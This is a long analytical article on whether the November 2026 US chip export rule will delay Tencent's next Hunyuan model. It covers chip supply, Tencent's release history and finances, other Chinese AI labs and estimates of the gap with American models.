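Some Chinese designers have relied on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC has suspended some Chinese orders, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. US rules already barred it from making the most powerful AI chips for Chinese designers without a licence, and the November rule tightened the checks on factories. Chinese-designed chips can therefore be just as exposed to US controls as American ones. Designers who lose their place at TSMC will probably turn to SMIC, lengthening the queue there.

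Nvidia supplied 55% of China's AI chips in 2025, according to Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, cited by Kok and colleagues. If Nvidia supplied none and demand stayed the same, the other suppliers would have to sell 2.2 times as much to make up the difference. Demand has risen steeply since, and the 55% excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Each is worth about three quarters of an H100, so all of Huawei's customers would share roughly 460,000 H100 equivalents. Huawei's output may be much higher in 2027, but it would have to be about four times the 2026 target just to replace the growth the Institute for Progress had expected abroad that year.

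Tencent's three rental deals abroad are estimated to cover nearly 150,000 H100 equivalents. Replacing that capacity would take almost 200,000 Ascend 910Cs, or a third of Huawei's planned output for 2026. The tens of thousands of chips that Tencent might need to run Hy4 Flash look obtainable. This is partly why Mitchell's confidence about inference is consistent with Lau's worry about training.

### The Nvidia budget for 2027

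Tencent may move up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, according to the Reuters report of 2 December in AsiaOne. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. The budgets cover chips and computing services, so some of the money was presumably for the kind of rentals that the November rule restricts. Tencent has not confirmed the plan or published the size of its Nvidia budget.

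"Up to half" is a maximum, so Tencent expects to keep at least half the budget for Nvidia. Nvidia has stopped selling to China and large rentals abroad need licences, so Tencent may be counting on rentals too small to need a licence, on companies that already have Nvidia chips in China, or on an agreement between Washington and Beijing. It may also be holding the money back because there are not enough good Chinese chips to spend it on.

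A yuan spent on a Chinese chip may buy more or less computing power than a yuan spent on a B300 at the current high price, and the software work adds to the cost. If the three companies all raise their orders while production is nearly fixed, much of the extra money could go into higher prices. The budget is therefore better evidence of what Tencent wants than of what it will receive in 2027.

### Alibaba's own chips

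Alibaba has gone further than Tencent in designing AI chips. Its subsidiary T-Head makes the Zhenwu 810E, which has 96 GB of memory and links to other chips at 700 GB per second, compared with 900 for Nvidia's H100. On Alibaba's 19 November results call, Eddie Wu said T-Head's current chips were "already capable of fully supporting" the training of even ultra-large models, Ganglani reports.

Wu did not say that Alibaba had trained its best Qwen model on its own chips. The Information reported in September 2025 that Alibaba had used them for smaller models, so the claim is based on some experience. But a chip that can in principle support the training of a very large model may still be in short supply or slower than the alternatives. Alibaba also plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which gives Wu a reason to describe the chips favourably. A published account of a large Qwen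 run that included the number of chips, the share of peak speed they reached and the failures would settle much of the question.

Alibaba was more cautious elsewhere on the call, and does not expect its own chips to prevent the shortage from affecting it. Wu expected T-Head's production to rise substantially only in 2027 or 2028, and said Alibaba would then have more control over how fast it updates its models. In the meantime, he said, the new rules would affect next year's products and services, and growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30% and 45%, from 53% in the latest quarter. He said it was too early to say what would happen to Qwen.

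Designing its own chips still gives Alibaba some advantages. Its chip and model engineers can plan together, and it doesn't have to compete with other customers for T-Head's products. It can also spread the cost of the software over both its own models and its cloud customers. But if a T-Head design turns out badly, or T-Head loses the factory that makes it, Alibaba has more to lose than a company that only buys chips.

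Tencent can choose among suppliers and avoid most of the cost of designing chips, and its stake in Enflame gives it some influence over one of them. Using several suppliers works well for inference, because one group of servers can use Huawei's chips and the next Enflame's. It works less well for training, because different kinds of chips need different software and run at different speeds, so the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones at every step. If Tencent bought 10,000 chips from each of two suppliers, it would in practice have two training clusters of 10,000, and its engineers would have to make Hunyuan work on both.

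## What the remarks show about Tencent's model plans

Lau gave no date for the next version of Hunyuan, so the only way to measure a delay is against Tencent's past releases. That record covers less than a year, because Tencent rebuilt its model team and training systems at the start of 2026. At this year's pace, the full Hy5 was not due until about March 2027. A short delay probably wouldn't do much harm to Tencent's products, but a long one would hurt its plans to make money from AI.

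### The rebuilt team

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, leads the work on Hunyuan. He is a former OpenAI researcher and was 28 when he joined in late 2025, according to a commentary that 东方财富网 published on 25 November 2026. Longport's *Tencent Hy3 Preview Launches, Report Card Released After Yao Shunyu's Join* reports that he also heads the large language model and AI infrastructure departments, so he oversees both the models and the systems Tencent trains them on.

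Hunyuan had a weak reputation before Yao arrived. The commentary cites earlier reports that Tencent employees preferred Claude, from the US company Anthropic, or Zhipu's GLM. Under Yao, according to 中国企业家杂志, the team decides what a model is for and what it must do before choosing its design and size. It has also rebuilt its data processing and the training that follows the main run. Small groups now handle hard problems that used to go to large teams, which is meant to shorten the time from an idea to a usable model.

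Hy3 preview was the first model produced with the new systems, according to Tencent's model card, *Hy3 preview*. Tencent began training it at the end of January and released it less than three months later, Longport reports. On the November call, Lau cited the Hunyuan team as an example of successful reorganisation because it had started from scratch and reached the top group in China within a year. But a team that works in short cycles has to train often, so a chip shortage could reverse some of its gains in speed.

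### Previews and generations

| Version | Release in 2026 | Time since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| Hy3 preview | Late April | First release after the rebuild |
| Hy3 | July | Two to three months |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August | One to two months |
| Hy4 | 4 November | Almost ten weeks |
| Hy4 Flash (smaller model) | 16 November | 12 days |

Most of these dates come from Tencent. Its announcement of Hy3 dates the preview to April, and 卫夕指北 specifies the end of April and dates Hy3 to July. Tencent's announcement of Hy4 preview (2026) is dated 28 August, and its press release for Hy4 came out on 4 November. Sources differ by a day on Hy4 Flash. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash* (2026) reports a launch on Monday 16 November, while Tencent's English press release (2026) followed on the 17th.

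Excluding Flash, Tencent released a major version about every two months, the same figure 凤凰网科技 gives. But two of the four versions were previews of models that Tencent finished later, and it has moved to a new generation only once since the rebuild. Hy4 preview came four months after Hy3 preview, and the full Hy4 came three to four months after the full Hy3.

One four-month interval is not much to base a forecast on. It may also include some delay, because Tencent was already short of chips. Tang complained in August, the month of Hy4 preview, that the shortage had slowed training.

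### What "the next version" could be

Lau's phrase could refer to at least three different releases:

| Possible meaning | Date at this year's pace | Work that a shortage could slow |
|---|---|---|
| An update to Hy4 | No earlier example since the rebuild | Mainly reinforcement learning |
| Hy5 preview | Around the end of December 2026 | Experiments, the main run and later training |
| The full Hy5 | February or March 2027 | All of the above, plus further training after the preview |

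Tencent could plausibly release an update to Hy4. Its rivals already release numbered updates between generations, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek V4.1 model, which Tencent's press release compares with Hy4. Tencent also improved Hy4 a good deal between the preview and the final version without making it larger. In Tencent's own tests, the share of answers with made-up information fell from 12.95% to 7.2%, and errors from unsupported assumptions fell from 23.1% to 5.6%. The final version could also understand images and operate a computer's graphical interface, both new for Hunyuan.

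Lau probably meant Hy5, because he was explaining how a loss of computing power affects training, and a new generation needs far more computing power than an update. However, "the next version" most naturally refers to the preview, which customers would see first, and none of the accounts of the call makes clear which he meant.

Tencent's announcements and the published accounts of its August and November calls give no date for Hy5. 卫夕指北 names no analyst behind the turn-of-the-year date and seems to derive it from the two-month rhythm. That date is reasonable for a preview but about two months too early for the full model. A full release in March would be on time by this year's standard, though many reports would probably call it late. If no preview has appeared by the end of February, that would be better evidence of a delay.

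Tencent does not usually announce release dates far ahead. At the end of October, Tang (English name Dowson Tong) said only that Hy4 and Hy4 Flash would come soon, according to TechNode's *Tencent says upcoming Hy4 and Hy4 flash models will support visual understanding* (2026). Hy4 came out within about a week. Tencent could therefore have postponed Hy5 by several months without missing a public deadline. Lau's warning is a little more believable because he had no missed deadline to excuse, although managers often like to lower investors' expectations when they can blame something outside the company.

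Tencent has announced a target for quality. The commentary on 东方财富网 quotes management's hope that Hunyuan 5 will be truly "SOTA" (state of the art).

Even the turn of the year may have been an optimistic date for a Hy5 preview. If the preview took as long to train as Hy3 preview, Tencent would have had to start by about the beginning of October to meet that date. The Financial Times reported the Oracle lease around then, and Tencent reportedly wanted the lease partly to train its next generation of models. So either Tencent had already begun training Hy5 on other chips when Lau spoke, or it was going to miss the turn of the year anyway.

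Tencent also needed more chips to maintain its pace of releases. In the earlier example, training a model that needed four times as much computation as Hy4 took 118 days on 10,000 H100s, almost the whole interval between the two previews. That leaves hardly any time for experiments beforehand or reinforcement learning afterwards. If Hy5 needs that much computation, it can be late because new chips don't arrive, even if Tencent keeps every chip it has.

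Tencent is trying to get some of the improvement from its own models. Tencent says in the Hy4 press release that Hy4 helped optimise the training systems for smaller models of the same design. That could save some chip time, but Tencent gives no figure and does not mention using the method for a model of Hy4's size.

### How good Hy4 is

A delay matters less if the current model is good, and Hy4 did well in two outside rankings. It ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena as of 6 November, according to Tencent's results announcement. Agent Arena compares how well models carry out real tasks, including how often they finish a task and how satisfied users are. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Hy4 second in China behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the commentary on 东方财富网.

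The rankings probably differ because they measure different things. Hy4 seems to be especially good at the office and agent work Tencent designed it for, and slightly weaker than Kimi across a broader range of tests. Tencent also picked a favourable date for the Agent Arena ranking, two days after the launch, and competitors may have overtaken Hy4 since then. Both rankings compare Hy4 with other Chinese models, so they don't show how far Tencent is from its goal of matching the best in the industry.

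Tencent's own comparisons are more flattering to Hy4. In one of them, 213 finance professionals judged answers to 579 tasks without knowing which model had produced them. Hy4 scored 3.04, just ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 2.97, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both scored 2.68. Most of the judges worked outside Tencent, and the blind format is a good safeguard. But Tencent had prepared Hy4 for this subject by training it on tens of thousands of finance tasks. Tencent also claims first place only among open models.

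Hy4 should remain a respectable model in China for some months. It is unlikely to stay near the top much longer than that, since Tencent replaced Hy3 after three to four months.

### Products that can manage without a new Hunyuan

WorkBuddy is best protected against delays to Hunyuan because its users can choose other companies' models. If a competitor releases something better than Hy4, Tencent can add it and keep the customer. In *三年态度大变，对于AI马化腾不想再等了*, 何畅 (2026) suggests that uncertainty about computing power is probably one reason for this approach. Lau did not give this reason, and Tencent would have good commercial reasons to offer several models in an office agent anyway.

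Hy4 is still not easy to replace there. Tencent developed it together with WorkBuddy, and says it came first among models available in mainland China in nine of 12 kinds of office work. An outside model may be stronger in general but still do worse with Tencent's own documents, calendars and meetings.

Hy4 Flash also gives Tencent some time before it needs Hy5. In a comparison by Tencent, Flash scored 52.2 points to Hy4's 56.2 and cost 0.038 yuan per automated task, according to EconoTimes. Hy4 cost about 24 times as much. Many customers would accept a score 7% lower at that price, and they may not care much about when Hy5 comes out. But Lau is counting on the stronger model to earn the money, he told a JPMorgan analyst who asked whether Flash would lower the average token price in WorkBuddy. If Hy5 is late, Tencent would probably keep gaining users but earn less from each than it otherwise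 would.

Xiaowei, an AI assistant inside WeChat, depends even less on the next Hunyuan. 卫夕指北 reports that it runs on WeLM, a relatively small model from WeChat's own team. Xiaowei had 30 million daily users in November, according to ifeng's *腾讯2026年Q3财报* (2026), and Tencent's public relations director presented this as the first such figure the company had released. That is only about 2% of WeChat's monthly accounts, because Tencent is still testing the assistant with a limited group. Lau expects that even if Tencent opened Xiaowei to all 1.4 billion users, the assistant would cost less per quarter than the Yuanbao chatbot did earlier in the year.

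Lau said Xiaowei was deliberately less capable than Muse, Meta's competing assistant. He expects Xiaowei to catch up in 12 to 18 months as computing becomes more efficient. Until then, an assistant that mostly helps people find services and place orders can be useful without a leading model. Catching up might be harder if the chip shortage lasts, since training WeLM also requires chips.

Tencent has retreated most on its chatbot, Yuanbao. It gave away 1 billion yuan to promote the chatbot at the Lunar New Year, and the app briefly topped Apple's list of free apps in China. Yet according to the commentary on 东方财富网, Yuanbao has only 37 million monthly users, compared with more than 400 million for ByteDance's Doubao. Lau admitted that Yuanbao had been less successful than Tencent expected and said the company had sharply cut spending on it. Its team now focuses on better features, such as AI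 search, instead of gaining more users.

These decisions were not a response to the November rule. WorkBuddy already offered several models, and growth in Tencent's sales and marketing spending had slowed all year, from 44% in the first quarter to 26% in the second and 6% in the third. Tencent seems to have chosen the product plan mainly to control costs and put resources into WorkBuddy. The plan also gives Tencent some protection if its next model is late, but Lau did not present it that way.

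### When the other suppliers are short of chips too

Offering several models in WorkBuddy protects Tencent if Hunyuan alone falls behind, but much less if the others do too. Those other models come mostly from Chinese companies that face the same chip restrictions. Lau said the restrictions set back everyone in China, and other laboratories there are also releasing models more slowly.

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, Tencent can keep running its copy whatever happens to the developer. The shortage threatens the next round of models and may make developers less willing to give them away. A company that struggles to get enough chips may prefer to charge for its best model, and some of these developers sell services that compete with Tencent's.

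A general delay also has an advantage for Tencent, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. A company there that is unhappy with Hy4 would mostly be choosing among other delayed Chinese models. Tencent would suffer more if a direct competitor had enough chips to stay on schedule. ByteDance is the most obvious candidate, since it reportedly bought computing power less cautiously than Tencent. On the evening of Tencent's results, ByteDance announced that its office agent had passed 8 million daily users after three months, while Tencent's WorkBuddy had just over 10 million after eight months.

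### The commercial pressure

WorkBuddy is Tencent's best evidence that it can sell AI. 李 (2026) reports in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* that, according to Lau, WorkBuddy's annualized revenue based on the previous seven days was more than $500 million, over twice that of Tencent's video meeting service. That is roughly $10 million in one week. Some users spend as much as 40,000 yuan a month on tokens, far more than a normal office software subscription costs in China.

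卫夕指北 gives two reasons to treat the yearly figure with caution. The week came soon after the launch of Hy4 and included the end of a free offer on 15 November, so it may have been unusually good. Lau also spoke of gross revenue, and Tencent pays some of that to other developers for access to their models. A better Hunyuan would let Tencent keep more of the money, which is a strong commercial reason to train one even though WorkBuddy can run without it.

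At that rate, WorkBuddy would bring in about 0.9 billion yuan a quarter. The quarterly loss on Tencent's new AI products is far larger, though Tencent does not state it directly. It reported an adjusted operating profit of 68.1 billion yuan for the third quarter, and 83.3 billion without the new products:

83.3 billion − 68.1 billion = 15.2 billion yuan

Tencent's definition mainly covers Hunyuan, Yuanbao, WorkBuddy, Xiaowei and the programming tool CodeBuddy. By the same method, 卫夕指北 calculates losses of 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter and 10.5 billion in the second. Only about 2 billion yuan of the second-quarter loss arises before research, marketing and administrative expenses are counted. Most of the rest is research and development, so the loss comes mainly from building AI and much less from serving users.

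A delay to Hy5 would not reduce this spending much. Tencent has to pay its researchers whether or not they have enough chips, and it would have moved on to another model after Hy5 anyway. But the delay would postpone the revenue that is supposed to justify the losses. Tencent can afford to wait, since its other businesses earned more than five times what the new AI products lost, though its shareholders may be less patient.

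Pony Ma was impatient even before the rule came out. In January, as 何畅 recalls, he told staff that Tencent preferred steady progress, but admitted that it had been nine months to a year slower than its peers in its judgement of AI. In June Yao was still calling AI "a long-term game" (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*). But on 11 November, at the company's 28th anniversary, Ma said that Tencent faced a matter of life and death. He wanted half the people in its core businesses to defend them and the other half to work on new ones.

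Leaders exaggerate in such speeches to motivate people, and Tencent's games and advertising are not about to disappear. Still, Ma gave this one five days before BIS released the rule, so he was probably reacting to competition rather than the rule. Lau then had to tell investors that the model central to the plan might be late.

Tencent wants a better model because it trails ByteDance and Alibaba in selling access to models. According to figures from the research firm IDC cited by 中国企业家杂志, ByteDance's cloud business had 45.1% of the revenue in China in the first half of 2026 and Alibaba's had 25.2%. IDC counted Tencent among the "others", which together had 12.3%. The magazine concludes that most of WorkBuddy's 100 trillion daily tokens come from Tencent's own products rather than outside customers.

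Those figures are from before Hy4, and Tencent's revenue from selling model access more than tripled between the second and third quarters. Lau said a state-of-the-art model would let Tencent build a very large business selling tokens and use WorkBuddy for harder tasks. Hy4 and Flash may be good enough to win some of that business now. If Hy5 is late, Tencent will have to compete for the rest mostly on price.

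## Whether the remarks show that US controls work

Supporters of US export controls can treat Lau's remark as an admission that the controls work. The president of one of China's largest technology companies told investors that chip restrictions would affect training and might delay its next model, an effect close to the stated purpose of the November rule.

The remarks show that the controls work only if Lau meant what he said, the rule is the cause of the slowdown, and other Chinese companies are in a similar position. If the aim is also to preserve an American lead, later Chinese models must also fall further behind American ones, and the loss of computing power must outweigh the help the rule gives to Chinese chipmakers.

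The controls could "work" by delaying Chinese models, keeping American models ahead, or reducing the military and security risk from Chinese AI. Lau's remark is direct evidence only about delay, because he was talking about a commercial product and did not compare it with American models. US policy has not been clear about the aim. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a February 2026 memo from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, argued that the US was sending "mixed signals" by licensing H200 sales to China while Congress moved to restrict remote access.

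### Whether Lau meant it

Tencent's shares trade in Hong Kong, where it is an offence to knowingly or recklessly give investors misleading information that is likely to make them trade. Tencent is therefore unlikely to have invented a shortage. The law is less of a check on a forecast that a model "may" take longer, because nobody could easily prove it false.

Lau also had reasons to exaggerate. Tencent's operating profit had just fallen while its spending on AI had risen sharply, and a delay caused by Washington is easier to explain to shareholders than one caused by Tencent's own engineers. He may also have wanted help from Beijing, such as permission to import H200s or priority for Chinese chips. But if he wanted the November rule relaxed, he would have done better to call it useless than to confirm that it hurts Tencent.

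Lau probably believed his own warning, but Tencent's actions are more convincing than his words. The company was leaving contracts for computing power that it had already paid for, and Tang had complained about the shortage in an internal magazine three months earlier, when there was no rule to blame.

He was still making a prediction, because the rule took effect the day after he spoke and Tencent could not yet have seen how it would affect a training run. Some later accounts leave out his "may". EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), published nine days after the call, reports that Tencent said its next model would be delayed.

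### The rule and the other causes of the shortage

Tencent was short of chips well before November. Beijing was holding up H200 imports, use of WorkBuddy was growing, and Tencent had bought chips cautiously. The next Hunyuan model might have been late even without any new US rule.

But even with the other causes of the shortage unchanged, Tencent would very likely have had more chips for training in 2027 without the rule. It had found a way around the other limits by renting chips abroad, and its three reported deals would have given it up to about 150,000 H100 equivalents. Nearly all of that computing power now depends on licences. Beijing could undo much of the damage by letting through the 600,000 H200s it is holding up, which have about four times the computing power covered by those three deals. The two governments therefore share responsibility for the shortage.

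Prices offer some evidence that the rule matters. Renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips for an hour cost $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The newspaper also reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. Yet in China, the price of a B300 server had risen fivefold since the start of the year. If chips were scarce everywhere, rental prices should have risen too. But the 7% fall is small, and some of it may have come before the rule.

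Tencent's shortage in August is some evidence that the earlier US controls were working, since they are a large part of the reason the company needed to rent abroad, but it is not evidence that the November rule works.

### Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba

If Tencent were the only company affected, its customers could switch to another Chinese model and China as a whole would lose little. Other companies have reported problems, but some reports are firmer than others, and they cite different causes.

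| Company | Reported effect | Who said so | Other causes or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Next Hunyuan may take longer | Lau, publicly | Shortage since at least August |
| Alibaba | "Too early" to judge the effect on Qwen | Wu, publicly | Its own chip output rises substantially only in 2027 or 2028 |
| Moonshot | Gap between major models could grow from six months to 12 or more | People familiar with the matter | Only if it loses all computing power abroad |
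| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 late, and could slip to early 2027 or beyond | People familiar with the matter | American companies' measures against distillation |

Moonshot's warning is the most dramatic. If chips limit its pace, doubling the time between models would mean losing half its computing power. Chinese companies are estimated to have an average of 30% of their computing power abroad, but a larger share is plausible for a start-up that rents most of its chips. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, calculates that with that delay the next generation, Kimi K4, would not arrive until mid-2027. He also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

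Tencent has large data centres of its own, so it should be less exposed. If it lost 30% of its computing power and all its work slowed in proportion, its four-month gap between generations would grow to about 5.7 months. The full Hy5 would then come out seven weeks later, in late April 2027 instead of early March. That fits Lau's cautious wording much better than a half-year delay would.

The delay to GLM-5.5, a model from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), is weaker evidence that US controls work than the headlines suggest. Z.AI had planned to release the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at detecting and blocking distillation. By that account, GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule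 partly for a reason unrelated to export controls. The November rule threatens to delay it further.

On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4 instead. The company built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Z.AI has an obvious interest in saying this while its flagship is late. If the claim is even partly true, judging a laboratory by its missing flagship overstates how much it has slowed down.

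Alibaba's position is mixed. Wu warned about next year's products and services, and Kok and colleagues report that he also said he might scale back the company's long-term plans for data centres. But Ganglani quotes him as saying that Alibaba's progress with domestic computing power was "already ahead of our original expectations", and the company kept its revenue targets for 2030. EconoTimes adds that Alibaba plans to train its next model on Chinese chips. If it does, the next Qwen will be a better test of whether the controls work than Wu's and Lau's remarks in November.

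A general slowdown is therefore likely, and a Maybank analyst told Kok and colleagues that he expected it to worsen in the coming months. But only two of the four companies have spoken publicly, and no one has yet reported a delay that the November rule alone clearly caused.

### The gap with American models

Chinese models could come out later without falling further behind if American models also slowed down or Chinese engineers found better methods. Most public estimates of the gap compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. This is a reasonable but imperfect measure of the gap between Chinese and American models, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese but Alibaba and others keep some of their best models closed.

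*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

Epoch AI's own index shows an average gap of four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines 17 tests and finds a much larger gap on the tests with private questions.

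| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro when its parameters came out, 4 November | 64 days |
| Raschka | The same model on 3 December | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, earlier average | Index of many tests | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Index of many tests | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
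| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |

The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can prepare for a public test, sometimes without meaning to, when its questions end up in the training text. All these estimates could also be too low, since American companies may have stronger models they have not released.

None of the estimates shows any effect of the November rule. Moonshot had finished Kimi K3.1 Pro before BIS released the rule. Raschka's 93-day lag includes the 29 days since the model's parameters came out, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If Moonshot took six months to replace K3.1 Pro and nobody else overtook it, the lag would reach about eight months just before the new model came out. If the replacement took 12 months, the lag would reach about 14. Longer gaps between releases could therefore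 increase the usual lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last one.

If the delay does not improve the next model, the effect is more direct. A model that would have been two to three months behind at release would be eight or nine months behind after a six-month delay. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar figure of "up to nine months". By Mozilla's figures, closed models double the length of task they can complete every 5.5 months. At that rate, their present advantage in task length is a factor of about 1.7, and another six months would raise it to about 3.7.

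The gap may well grow less than that, partly because catching up takes far less computing power than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later and scored 148 on Epoch's index against GPT-5's 150, a difference within the margin of uncertainty. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference in computation. A laboratory that can follow so closely with so little computing power may be able to cope with having fewer chips. Chinese companies also publish many of their methods, so an improvement at one laboratory soon helps the others, including Tencent.

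Distillation makes it harder to say what is holding Chinese models back. If Chinese companies have kept up partly by training on American models' answers, the new safeguards could widen the gap even if export controls had no effect. Experts disagree about how much distillation matters. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the American accusations, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. Moonshot has since begun distilling models from Google and Meta, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, so the safeguards have not stopped distillation.

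The new chip rule and the better safeguards arrived at about the same time, so if the gap widens in 2027, it will be difficult to tell how much each contributed. Supporters of the controls will probably credit the rule.

### How much renting weakened the controls

Supporters of the November rule see the small gap as a reason to tighten the controls. They argue that Chinese companies kept up because they could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict remote access to such chips. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill* quotes the argument that China's AI ambitions were "being fueled by its access to American chips" in other countries. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, argues more generally that access to computing power largely determines how fast AI can progress, and that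 limiting it has become a matter of national security.

The numbers support this view fairly well. Chinese companies had roughly 30% of their computing power abroad, and that capacity was growing fast, so a control on shipments was bound to lose much of its effect.

Smuggling was another large gap in the controls. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and through shipments via South-East Asia. A researcher cited by EconoTimes estimated that China's domestic AI computing power came about equally from Chinese-made chips, legally imported chips, and chips obtained by getting around the rules.

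If that estimate and the 30% figure are both right, smuggled chips made up a third of the remaining 70%, or about 23% of Chinese companies' total. Renting was therefore the largest gap, though not by much. The researcher stressed that the smuggling figure was uncertain. He also thought smuggling had peaked by mid-2025, while renting was still growing, so renting was probably the right gap to close next.

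Preventing companies from renting restricted chips may make smuggling more profitable. Prices for these chips inside China have already risen, and companies that can no longer rent them will pay more for smuggled ones. The November rule is meant to limit this by requiring licences for shipments to five countries, but its effect depends on enforcement. The rule could affect companies like Tencent more than small firms in China that are determined to get the chips, because Tencent has foreign shareholders and a great deal of business abroad, and so has more to lose from buying smuggled chips.

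In April, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that export controls alone would "largely fail" to slow Chinese AI, and that weak enforcement and smuggling were only part of the reason. Renting was still legal then, seven months before the November rule, so Lau's remark is some evidence against that argument. But a delay of a few months would not refute it, because Chinese companies could still catch up later.

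### The push towards Chinese chips

Critics of the controls like to quote Lau's forecast that the restrictions would "speed up" China's chip industry. He had more political reason to say this than anything else in his answer, since Beijing wants companies to use Chinese chips, but the reasoning is sound. As long as Tencent could rent Nvidia's chips in Japan, it had little reason to spend months adapting its training software to Huawei's. Now it has to, and its orders will give Chinese designers money and practical experience.

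Kok and colleagues say the change turned domestic chips from a back-up plan into a priority. They quote the economist Tan Kong Yam, who says China has learned that it "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that China should keep access to his company's chips. He is right that a customer that has rebuilt its software for another chip is hard to win back.

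David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the strongest case on the other side, arguing that Chinese chips are falling further behind in large part because of the controls. He says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% of the American level of advanced AI computing power. The 2027 figure comes from the companies' own plans, which can change, but the difference in output is too large for a few missed targets to matter.

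More orders cannot raise Chinese production much in the short run, because factories there are already nearly full. Beijing was also promoting domestic chips and blocking Nvidia's long before November, so some of China's future production would have happened anyway, and only the extra production that results from the rule should count against it. If Huawei produces twice its 2026 target in 2027, or about 920,000 H100 equivalents, and a quarter of that is due to the rule, the gain would be 230,000. That is about a twelfth of the 2.8 million that Chinese companies had been expected to have abroad by the end of 2027.

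On those assumptions, the loss is much larger than the gain for at least the next year. After that, it is much less certain which is larger. New factories take years to build, and the rule gives Chinese companies a reason to pay for them. If Huawei eventually makes chips good enough to train leading models, the US will have lost both a market and a means of pressure. Lau's remark supports both halves of this argument, since he expected a delay soon and a stronger Chinese industry later. He didn't say when the stronger industry would make up for the delay.

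Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, takes a middle position, according to EconoTimes. She expects Chinese chips to handle some inference but not the training of leading models, and thinks the gap with American companies could widen over the next two years as they install more powerful Nvidia chips. She also expects China to keep spreading existing AI through its industries, which does not require the best model.

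### Military and security risk

Lau's remark is of little use for judging whether the controls make the US safer. Hunyuan is a commercial model that runs in office software and chat services, and a delay to its next version does not mean that China's armed forces have less computing power. Beijing could give military users priority for the chips already in the country. Those users may also not need a new model, and Chinese chips can already run existing ones.

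Some of the risk also comes from models that are already public. On 29 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a report that Z.AI's GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can keep using it regardless of export controls.

A delay could still help if the next generation of Chinese models is more dangerous, because software companies would have a few more months to find and fix weaknesses. Feith also points out that computing power affects how widely a country can deploy its models as well as how good they are, so a shortage of chips might limit large-scale military use. Judging that would require knowing what China's armed forces run, on which chips, and how much they depend on companies like Tencent. No one asked Lau about any of this on the earnings call.
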